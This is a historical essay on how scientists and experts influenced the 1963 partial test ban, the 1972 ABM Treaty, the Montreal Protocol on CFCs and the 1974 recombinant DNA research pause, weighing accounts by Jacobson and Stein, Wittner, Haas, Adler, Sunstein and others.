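Muffling even a 10-kiloton bomb this well would take a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. Many scientists doubted that anyone could dig one. But Bethe, who had told the Geneva conference that cavities would not work, accepted Latter's theory even though it weakened the case for the treaty he wanted. The government kept the theory secret until late 1959, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. For most of that year, therefore, Americans argued in public about earthquake statistics, while the officials and scientists who knew about the theory worried more about tests hidden in cavities.

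American, British and Soviet experts met again in November and December 1959 and could not agree on how strong a signal an explosion produces. Barth gives the formulas that the two sides fitted to the American tests, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton explosion, the formulas give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07, but for a 1-kiloton explosion they give 3.65 and 4.2. By the American figures, 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviet experts put the number at 3,000 because they left out measurements from stations at certain distances, which they considered unreliable.

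Every scientist took his own country's side, but Barth finds no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were so uncertain that each group could sincerely hold the position that suited its government. The Americans' agreement on muffling is harder to attribute to politics, because both Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Bethe, who supported one, defended the theory.

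The dispute was useful to people with opposite aims. Soviet diplomats could call the new American figures an excuse for delay, and opponents in Washington could say that nobody could police a ban. Jacobson and Stein note that calling more technical meetings suited both American officials who wanted a treaty and those who wanted to abandon the talks, since neither group had to give way.

Further research solved part of the problem. Americans had usually estimated that 60 to 100 unidentifiable earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union would be strong enough to qualify for inspection under their proposals, but by 1962 they had lowered the estimate to 10 to 15. Jacobson and Stein therefore reject the charge that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic. But better seismology could not change the Soviet government's view that foreign inspectors were spies.

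### From the testing pause to the Moscow talks

While the experts argued, the three governments had stopped testing. The pause began in November 1958 and covered underground tests, although nobody had built any control posts. It ended in August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Over three months, the Soviets carried out about 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. Bethe, one of the best-placed scientific advocates of a ban, concluded that the Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the pause. In January 1962 he said that a test ban as such was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue", though he later supported the 1963 treaty.

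The idea of a partial ban came largely from politicians. In November 1958 Senator Albert Gore suggested pursuing a partial ban instead of a complete one. He thought the United States could police a ban on atmospheric tests with its own instruments. The Eisenhower administration hinted at a partial ban in 1959 but wanted fairly extensive controls. At a disarmament conference in March 1962, Brazil's foreign minister proposed suspending atmospheric and underwater tests immediately, and other countries without nuclear weapons took up the idea. Britain and the United States proposed a draft treaty that August. All these proposals depended on the scientific finding that distant instruments could detect atmospheric tests, but they avoided the problem the scientists had spent most of their effort on.

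In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Barth thinks the crisis moved both governments to make a concentrated effort at arms control. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University and announced that the United States would forgo further atmospheric tests. In early July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a partial ban, for the first time without also demanding an unpoliced halt to underground tests.

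Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in only ten days. The Western delegates tried at first to discuss a complete ban, and had brought the seismologist Frank Press. They could not arrange for him to meet any Soviet seismologists, who were all supposedly out of town or busy. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which may have made an agreement with the West more attractive.

Kennedy still needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the government kept testing underground, maintained strong weapons laboratories and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. Kennedy promised all this in writing. He also encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for the treaty and told it which senators ought to hear from their constituents.

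Among the scientists who testified, Teller opposed the treaty, while Bethe, Pauling and the director of the Los Alamos laboratory supported it. Harold Brown, who had helped design the 650-post system in 1958 and had since become a Pentagon official, argued for the treaty against his former colleagues at Livermore. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

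### Presidents, protesters or scientists

Jacobson and Stein give much of the credit to Kennedy. They think Eisenhower never settled the disagreements within his government, and that without Kennedy's leadership there might have been no treaty. They used the records of the negotiations and interviewed many participants, including Eisenhower, Bethe and Teller, but they published three years after the treaty, long before most of the secret documents were opened to researchers. They also had much less information about the Soviet government than about the American one.

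Historians rely partly on memoirs by Kennedy's aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger for evidence of his motives. Sorensen reports Kennedy saying that he would "gladly forfeit his re-election" for the treaty. But Sorensen was a loyal aide writing after the president's assassination, which may have biased his recollection in Kennedy's favor. Kennedy's written promises to the Senate are better evidence of how much he wanted the treaty and what he would concede for it.

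The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much more weight to protest. His *Resisting the Bomb* draws on the files of peace movements and on formerly top secret government records. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave, he credits public opinion and antinuclear activism with both the testing pause of 1958 and Kennedy's signing of the treaty. The movement was large. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, he writes that the biggest British marches drew as many as 150,000 people.

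This seems to contradict Jacobson and Stein, who say that the American public took little interest in the negotiations except at a few moments. But much of their evidence about 1958 supports Wittner. Dulles warned the National Security Council that the United States was losing support abroad because of testing, and the State Department justified the pause partly by the pressure of public opinion. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, also says that the Soviet halt put Washington under great political pressure. The two accounts can both be right, since most Americans could ignore the technical talks while officials worried about organised campaigners and foreign opinion.

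The case for protest is weaker for 1963. Kennedy feared that he might lose in the Senate and had to help organise public support himself, so public pressure probably did not force him to act. Wittner's best evidence for that year concerns one campaigner, the magazine editor Norman Cousins. In *Looking Back*, Wittner accepts that Kennedy and Khrushchev deserve recognition but argues that Cousins was also crucial. In a ZNetwork article, he says that Cousins overcame Khrushchev's suspicions of Kennedy, persuaded Kennedy to change his approach to the Soviet Union, and wrote part of the American University speech. If so, Cousins did more for the treaty than most scientists. But his influence came from personal access to the two leaders, so it is only indirect evidence for the power of mass protest.

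Paul Rubinson's work on nuclear winter credits scientists with a modest influence on Gorbachev, but he is more pessimistic about their influence in general. His dissertation, *Containing science*, compares public campaigners such as Pauling, scientists who practised quiet, informal diplomacy, and government advisers such as Bethe. He argues that scientists gained influence only when they upheld nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate. His later book, *Redefining Science*, argues that the government dismissed scientists' moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional" and unscientific.

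The test ban supports much of this. Bethe argued in 1958 that a ban would preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons, and in 1963 the Senate approved the treaty after Kennedy had promised to go on improving them. Deterrence explains well why the ban was only partial, but it explains less well why governments gave up atmospheric tests, which Teller and others thought militarily useful. Public worry about fallout, which Pauling and Rotblat had done much to create, explains that better. Jacobson and Stein criticise Pauling and Teller for mixing politics with science, but think that policy might have stalled without people of such strong convictions. Rubinson's "only" is therefore too strong if influence includes creating public demand as well as advising on policy.

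Gronlund gives the scientists more credit, writing that the Pugwash meetings laid the groundwork for the treaty. The meetings may have helped each government understand the other, but she gives no example of a provision or decision that came from them. Agreement among scientists mattered less for a partial ban than it would have for a complete one, because each country could monitor the atmosphere for itself.

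The leaders' decisions are the easiest to connect to the result. Khrushchev had to stop insisting on a halt to underground tests, and Kennedy had to accept a treaty without inspections and get it through the Senate. Both seem to have been willing to go further than many people in their own governments. But they chose from options that others had prepared, at a time when years of alarm about fallout had made atmospheric testing hard to defend.

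### A ban that let testing continue

The United States exploded a nuclear device underground in Nevada on the day the Senate hearings opened. It exploded two more during the debate, one reportedly of about a megaton. Underground testing continued for decades. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet explosions to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Barth considers this limit only a marginal restriction. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

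The treaty worked much better as a public health measure than as a restraint on weapons. It ended atmospheric testing by the two countries with the largest arsenals, but their laboratories could keep developing new bombs. It may also have made a complete ban harder to achieve. Wittner observes that popular pressure faded once fallout was no longer a major public concern, and that some activists believed the danger had passed.

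Holding out for a complete ban in 1963 probably would not have worked. The Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the United States wanted, and Jacobson and Stein doubt that the Senate would have approved even the complete ban that the American government had proposed. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, blamed political and military conservatism on both sides. If the seismologists had agreed more, opponents would have lost a good argument, but they would probably still have voted against a complete ban.

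On the day the treaty came into force in October 1963, the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize for 1962. He and Rotblat deserve a good part of the credit for the warning about fallout, and therefore some credit for the treaty, which greatly reduced it. They had also wanted to stop the development of nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not do.

Scientists had a more direct effect on later limits. The American and Soviet governments did not ratify the 1974 treaty for years because they disagreed about how to measure underground explosions. In the late 1980s a small group of physicists from both countries proposed that joint teams measure one test in each country, using both sides' methods. The governments did so in 1988 and ratified the treaty in 1990. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found no reason for the United States not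 to sign a permanent ban on all nuclear tests, provided that it could withdraw in an emergency. Gronlund believes that this finding strongly influenced President Bill Clinton, who signed such a treaty in 1996. The Senate refused to ratify it, but the United States was still observing it when she wrote in 2023.

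## Case studies of expert influence on missile defence and the ozone layer

Historians of the test ban started from the documents and credited the people whose work they recorded, while some political scientists have started from a theory of when governments follow experts and tested it on particular treaties. The best-known such theory comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal International Organization. Other articles in the issue applied it to two successful cases of restraint, the 1972 treaty on missile defence and the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

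### Epistemic communities

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a policy project. Most groups lack at least one of these. Economists as a profession share methods but have different aims, though a school such as the Keynesians might qualify. Members of a lobby have the same aim but may disagree about causes. Haas thinks that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against their account of the problem, whereas a lobby would carry on.

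Experts can gain influence when leaders face an unfamiliar technical problem, especially after a shock, and are unsure what is in their own interest. The leaders consult specialists, who explain what is causing the problem, who stands to lose from it and which remedies would fail. Some of these specialists then take posts in ministries, advisory committees and international secretariats, where they can keep promoting their views after the crisis has passed. If colleagues abroad do the same, or if one government persuades others, several countries end up with similar policies.

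Like Boswell, Haas accepts that leaders may consult experts only for political cover. But he thinks these experts sometimes change policy in ways the leaders had not intended. His theory explains the experts' influence, not whether they are right, so a community of experts could be wrong about the world and still confirm it.

To show influence, a researcher has to identify the community's members, find out from their early writings and testimony what they believed, trace what they did, and name the plausible alternatives that governments dropped because of the community. Haas also asks for comparisons between countries where the community was active and those where it was not, and between the years before, during and after its activity. It would therefore count against the theory if a government had wanted the policy before it heard from the experts, if countries without such experts had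 adopted it just as early, or if a government had changed course when its costs or politics changed but expert opinion had not.

However, Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits how far any epistemic community gets its way, so an analyst could protect the theory from disproof by crediting every success to knowledge and blaming every failure on power. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, finds that most later research kept to groups of scientists and to single cases. This is a serious weakness, because testing the theory requires comparisons.

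### The argument against missile defence

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are interceptors for destroying incoming nuclear missiles. Two rival countries might both be safer without them, though this is counterintuitive and took some ingenuity to argue. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and enough interceptors to stop 100. The interceptors are nearly useless against a full attack. But if one country strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's missiles, it can stop the 100 fired in return. A modest defence therefore makes striking first more tempting and gives the other country a reason to build more missiles.

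Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) attributes this way of thinking to a community of American strategists and scientists. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to learn from and relied on the experts' models. The community included the economist Thomas Schelling and several of President Eisenhower's science advisers. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, had directed the staff of a government study in the 1950s that convinced him it was not feasible to protect the American population in an all-out nuclear war. In 1960 the journal Daedalus devoted an issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out.

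Adler describes these people as several factions with enough common ground to oppose their rivals. Some of the scientists would have preferred disarmament and accepted arms control only as a temporary measure. Because of these disagreements, the group fits Haas's definition only loosely, though perhaps no real group of experts would fit it perfectly.

The military's reaction is good evidence that the experts had supplied something new. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg as saying that most senior officers thought the theory odd. According to the theory, if vulnerable American missiles made Americans more likely to shoot first, then vulnerable Soviet missiles also endangered Americans, and perhaps the United States should neither aim at them nor defend its own cities. No general had a reason to invent this argument, but by the late 1960s Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was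 warning in public of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons.

Adler makes the bolder claim that Americans then taught the idea to the Soviet Union. Early in 1964 two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. That November the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an ABM system through Moscow. A group of American and Soviet specialists associated with Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist who later worked with Meselson on germ weapons, met for ten years from 1965. Soviet articles on possible changes in nuclear doctrine appeared in 1964 and 1965.

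These dates fit Adler's account but prove little. He lists other Soviet motives for signing the treaty, including the American lead in technology, a wish to make parity with the United States official, and the hope of moving money to the civilian economy. When McNamara explained the danger of missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin rejected the argument and defended the right to protect one's own people. A year later the Soviet government agreed to talks, only days after the US Senate voted to fund an ABM system called Sentinel. Soviet leaders may have accepted the theory by then, or feared a competition they expected to lose.

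### Evangelista's evidence from the Soviet side

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet records and interviews, partly fills this gap. Evangelista argues that Soviet physicists adopted the case against missile defence in meetings with Western colleagues and passed it on to Kosygin's government, which had earlier rejected it when an American defense secretary made it.

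Evangelista's explanation depends on how a state is organised. Independent experts had great difficulty reaching a Soviet leader, but power was so centralised that a leader they persuaded could act almost at once. In the United States, experts could much more easily find a hearing somewhere in Congress or the administration, but they then had to win over many other people.

His clearest example comes from July 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev, a few months after taking power, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Western campaigners and an international organisation of doctors had been urging a halt, and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a friend of Gorbachev, was in touch with Western scientists who wanted one. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, although the United States continued testing.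 In 1986 Velikhov's contacts led to an agreement under which American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

The moratorium by itself could have been propaganda, since it was easy to announce and embarrassed Washington. The seismometers are better evidence of the scientists' influence. Soviet governments had treated foreign inspectors as spies since the 1950s, and it is hard to think who else would have suggested letting a private American group do the monitoring. But both leaders would have had to agree to stop testing, and Velikhov had access only to the Soviet one. The Reagan administration refused to join the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

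### Congress and the ABM Treaty

James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) argues instead that American presidents shaped their nuclear policies to satisfy Congress and the voters, often against their own beliefs. Kennedy and Johnson claimed nuclear superiority in public while privately doubting that it was worth much. Nixon believed in superiority but had to defend a treaty that left Americans exposed to Soviet missiles, because Congress would not pay for the alternative.

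*The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the decision in enough detail to check this. Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive ABM race while he was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. A treaty would solve both problems. The experts' theory also gave him a strategic reason for a treaty, but he had enough reason to want one without it.

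Nixon came to office in 1969 committed to some kind of missile defence. In March his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen main sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce defences far better than any the Soviet Union could build. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a freeze. In August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote.

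Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system in the near future, so they began to favour a strict treaty. This would at least limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each country to one or two sites, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle. That summer the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile silos, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. By 1971 the Pentagon was asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and a later agreement reduced this to one.

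Expert ideas do not easily explain this sequence, because the theory of stability did not change between the summer of 1969 and the summer of 1970, while the Pentagon's position changed twice, each time following the mood in the Senate. Laird had made a similar calculation about germ weapons in 1969.

But scientists did help senators form their opinions. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported ABMs, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public or consulted part-time on defence opposed them. Some scientists testified to Congress in 1969, and one political scientist whom Adler cites thought that their testimony discredited the administration's simple equation of more arms with more security. Vietnam had also made senators tired of military spending, and many had heard from constituents who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. The vote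 was split 50–50, so almost any influence that moved a few senators can look decisive, and the result doesn't show which mattered most.

The people who made the treaty could support it for different reasons. The arms control agency thought missile defence was inherently dangerous. Laird and Packard thought the treaty would hold back the Soviet Union until American technology and politics were ready. They made sure it permitted research and some testing, and Pentagon and White House officials insisted on a clause allowing either country to withdraw. President George W. Bush used that clause in 2001, and the treaty ended the following year.

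Adler seems to be right about the design of the treaty and Cameron about the decision to sign it. Congress might still have underfunded Safeguard without the arms controllers. But it is hard to see why two governments would have signed a treaty limiting their own missile defences if nobody had persuaded them that it made sense.

### From a paper in Nature to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean metal parts for electronics. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured them in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. He assumed they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, asked what eventually happened to the gases, and published their answer in Nature in June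 1974.

CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then reacts with ozone (O₃), the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet rays:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer.

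The warning quickly reached American politics. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that in 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans, and a dozen states considered regulation. Consumers reacted even faster. Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other large companies followed. DuPont, the world's largest producer, said that CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and asked for two or three years of research before any regulation. In a newspaper advertisement, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's account, notes that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

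The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. By then Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a general power to protect the stratosphere. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, says that Radford Byerly, who worked for the House Science Committee, was largely responsible for the wording. This provision mattered a good deal later, but arguments about whether scientists or politicians deserve the credit rarely mention congressional staff.

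In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend controls to other uses, after an Academy report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimate to only 2 to 4 per cent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to act. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the resulting settlement required a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986.

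In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was the cause. DuPont nevertheless announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits on CFC production. A year later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

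Stronger evidence arrived almost immediately. In October 1987 Michael McElroy, a Harvard scientist, told the Senate that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists found that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs altogether. In 1990, 93 countries agreed in London to ban the chemicals outright.

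### Scientists, officials and the framing of knowledge

Haas himself wrote the special issue's article on ozone, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), based on more than 35 interviews. It describes a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials that persuaded individuals and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. In his account, the community had its greatest effect through the United States and DuPont, whose choices then changed the situation for every other government and company.

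His definition of the community makes this claim easier to support than it should be. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland and Farman among the members he identified, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the State Department officials in charge of American ozone policy. If the community includes the officials who make a country's policy, its influence on that policy is unsurprising. One would need to know what convinced Negroponte and Benedick, and whether they would have taken the same position without the scientists.

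Benedick's book, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), gives more weight to negotiation. He was the chief American negotiator, and he credits American leadership, close work between diplomats and scientists, and the efforts of Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme. Benedick had an obvious interest in showing that diplomacy mattered, but he also gave others credit, telling Congress in May 1987 that Senator John Chafee's bills to restrict CFCs had helped the negotiations. Chance also helped. A committee of three rotating members prepared the European Community's position, and the Community became freer to support strict controls when Britain, its most reluctant large member, was not on the committee.

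Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) challenges the idea that agreement among scientists produced the treaty. Scientists could not yet explain the ozone hole, so the negotiators officially left it out of the forecasts they worked from. Litfin argues that the hole still made precaution seem reasonable, and that officials who understood the science chose how to present it. The EPA, for example, said that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. This measure was a clever choice because it did not depend on disputed predictions of how much ozone the chlorine would destroy. Maxwell and Briscoe likewise observe that the political deadlock ended while the scientific argument was getting fiercer.

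Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) traces scientists' influence to organised assessments, in which many scientists jointly review what their field knows. Politicians could easily dismiss individual warnings because they could always find a scientist who disagreed. It was harder to ignore a three-volume review that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies produced in the mid-1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe provide evidence for this view. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used models and assumptions like those in the assessment and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Their managers accepted the finding and decided to support a limit on production.

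Litfin and Parson are closer than they first appear. The assessment made it hard to deny that continued growth was dangerous, but it could not establish how large a cut was prudent, which left plenty of room for framing. Parson's case is stronger for the years after Montreal. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of his book, recounts that scientific understanding changed greatly in those years and that the treaty called for regular assessments.

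### DuPont's profits and the American balance sheet

DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill or the money to make them. But customers would not pay these prices while CFCs were on sale, so only regulation could create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont also wanted to avoid strict American controls that its foreign rivals would escape. They consider the company's support for international regulation the critical moment in the controversy.

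Profit explains DuPont's preference for a global treaty better than it explains the timing. The company had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but dropped the research when the threat of regulation faded. It returned to them in 1986, when the EPA was under legal pressure to decide, the ozone hole was in the news and DuPont's own scientists were worried. European producers could also expect to profit from substitutes in the long run, yet they suspected a trick and held out for further growth in CFCs. DuPont's interest in regulation therefore seems to have depended on the scientific warning and the political reaction to it. Steed and McFarland's review led the company to propose a freeze rather than a cut, which was less than the scientists' evidence might have justified.

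Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* explains the treaty by the interests of the United States as a whole. Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that American officials compared costs and benefits and found that the country would gain enormously. The EPA published these estimates in 1988, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
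| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the treaty's benefits were about 170 times its costs. Even if every other country had refused, the United States would have gained about 65 dollars for each dollar it spent. The most important country therefore had good reason to act whatever the others did, whereas many treaties have to overcome each country's preference for letting the others pay.

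The EPA published its final figures after the negotiations ended, but officials had similar estimates during the administration's internal debate in 1987. Some of Reagan's appointees wanted weaker controls, and newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative. The president's economic advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer would be worth far more than the controls cost, and Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. According to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), Sunstein later credited Reagan with seeing past conservative ridicule of the scientists. Sunstein was urging action on climate change at the time, so the example suited his argument, but the policy record broadly supports him.

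The calculation of costs and benefits depended on scientists' work, so it is not an alternative to their influence as an explanation. Most of the benefits were skin cancers that Americans would avoid, and nobody could have counted them without atmospheric chemistry. The forecasts were also very sensitive to assumptions. In one set of projections that Haas cites, the harm to health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. The government did act in its own interest, as Sunstein says, but it learned what that interest was from experts, as Haas's theory predicts.

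Companies had more influence over what happened after 1987. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that governments could tighten the treaty only as fast as industry found replacements, and that governments never seriously considered developing replacements themselves. DuPont spent more than $30 million on the search for replacements in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Producers from several countries also shared the work of testing new chemicals for toxicity.

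Chemical companies' investments affected what governments asked for. DuPont invested in both HCFCs, which do some damage to ozone, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. The British company ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. By the early 1990s, most European governments wanted to phase out some of the transitional chemicals early, while the United States was more cautious. This was nearly the reverse of their positions before the Montreal Protocol. Both had the same scientific evidence, so commercial interest explains the difference much better than expert advice does.

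### Whether the cases can separate knowledge from cost

The two treaties differ both in how far the experts agreed and in what restraint cost:

| | Missile defence, 1972 | Ozone layer, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| What most of the experts accepted | Missile defences would speed up the arms race | Continued growth in CFCs would thin the ozone layer |
| What remained in dispute | Whether the United States should seek an advantage instead | The cause of the ozone hole |
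| Whether evidence could settle it | Hardly, without a nuclear war | Yes, and measurements soon did |
| What the United States gave up | A technology in which it expected to lead, though Congress was unwilling to pay for most of it | Cheap chemicals, at an estimated cost of $21 billion |
| What happened to the restraint | The United States withdrew in 2002 | Governments tightened it repeatedly, and it remains in force |

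Experts agreed more strongly on ozone than on missile defence, especially after 1987, because they could test their claims against measurements. The country also gave up less through restraint on ozone, relative to what it gained. Either difference would be a reason to expect a more lasting treaty, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. Fearon's formula gives the same answer, since two cases with two candidate causes leave 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom.

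Sunstein adds the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, where the two causes point in opposite directions. By then scientists largely agreed that people were warming the climate, but American officials expected the treaty to cost the country much more than it gained, and the United States stayed out. Kyoto and Truman's rejection of his advisers' nearly unanimous advice on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 both suggest that expert agreement is not enough when restraint requires a large sacrifice. In a response to a shorter version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objects that Sunstein understates important differences between the two environmental problems and relies too much on cost–benefit analysis. Even so, Kyoto is a more useful comparison than another success would be, because it helps separate the two causes.

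Changes over time within the ozone case offer slightly more evidence about the influence of experts. Between 1980 and 1983, predicted ozone loss fell sharply and efforts to regulate CFCs stalled. After 1985, the evidence grew more alarming and those efforts revived. The price of substitutes had not fallen much in the meantime, so cost alone cannot explain the change. But Reagan took office in 1981, and his appointees would probably have resisted new regulation even if the forecasts had stayed high.

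Britain comes closest to the comparison Haas asked for. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, and the government could easily consult them, yet it resisted deep cuts in CFCs throughout the Montreal negotiations. ICI still had a large CFC business to protect. In 1988 an official panel of British scientists reported on the growing evidence, and Margaret Thatcher's government began to call for much stricter controls. By then ICI was developing substitutes it wanted to sell.

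## Research pauses that scientists imposed on themselves

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked for restraint mainly from themselves and their colleagues, whereas the chemists who warned about CFCs were asking companies and consumers to give something up. The biologists got the restraint they asked for before any government had acted. Scientists have their best claim to have led restraint in cases like this one, where they could stop the work themselves.

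### The letter of July 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues made the first such hybrid in 1972. They had also planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan in 1971 from Berg's student Janet Mertz and worried that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into the human population. Berg was indignant but gave up the experiment.

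In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much simpler method. People began telephoning Berg for materials to carry out what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not thought about the dangers. At a conference that June, scientists discussed the problem for half an hour on the last morning, after many participants had gone home. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that they agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, but that only a slim majority wanted to publicise their letter. The Academy asked Berg to form a committee.

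The committee published its own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson. The letter asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, because the committee's members disagreed about how dangerous that was. They admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center, Berg stressed that they had never asked for a general halt.

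The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", though a breach would have been easy to hide. Scientists had some help enforcing it. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the publicly funded Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments. One commercial supplier shipped its enzymes with a notice that customers must not use them for the deferred work.

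Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. According to Distillations, federally funded laboratories could resume work in February 1975, after about seven months. Peterson says that experiments resumed only after federal guidelines appeared in June 1976, nearly two years after the letter. The difference probably depends on which experiments are counted, since the scientists allowed most of the work to resume in 1975 but continued to defer the most dangerous kinds.

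### Asilomar and the threat of outside rules

In February 1975 Berg's group brought 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Some of the scientists didn't want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become a permanent ban. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless.

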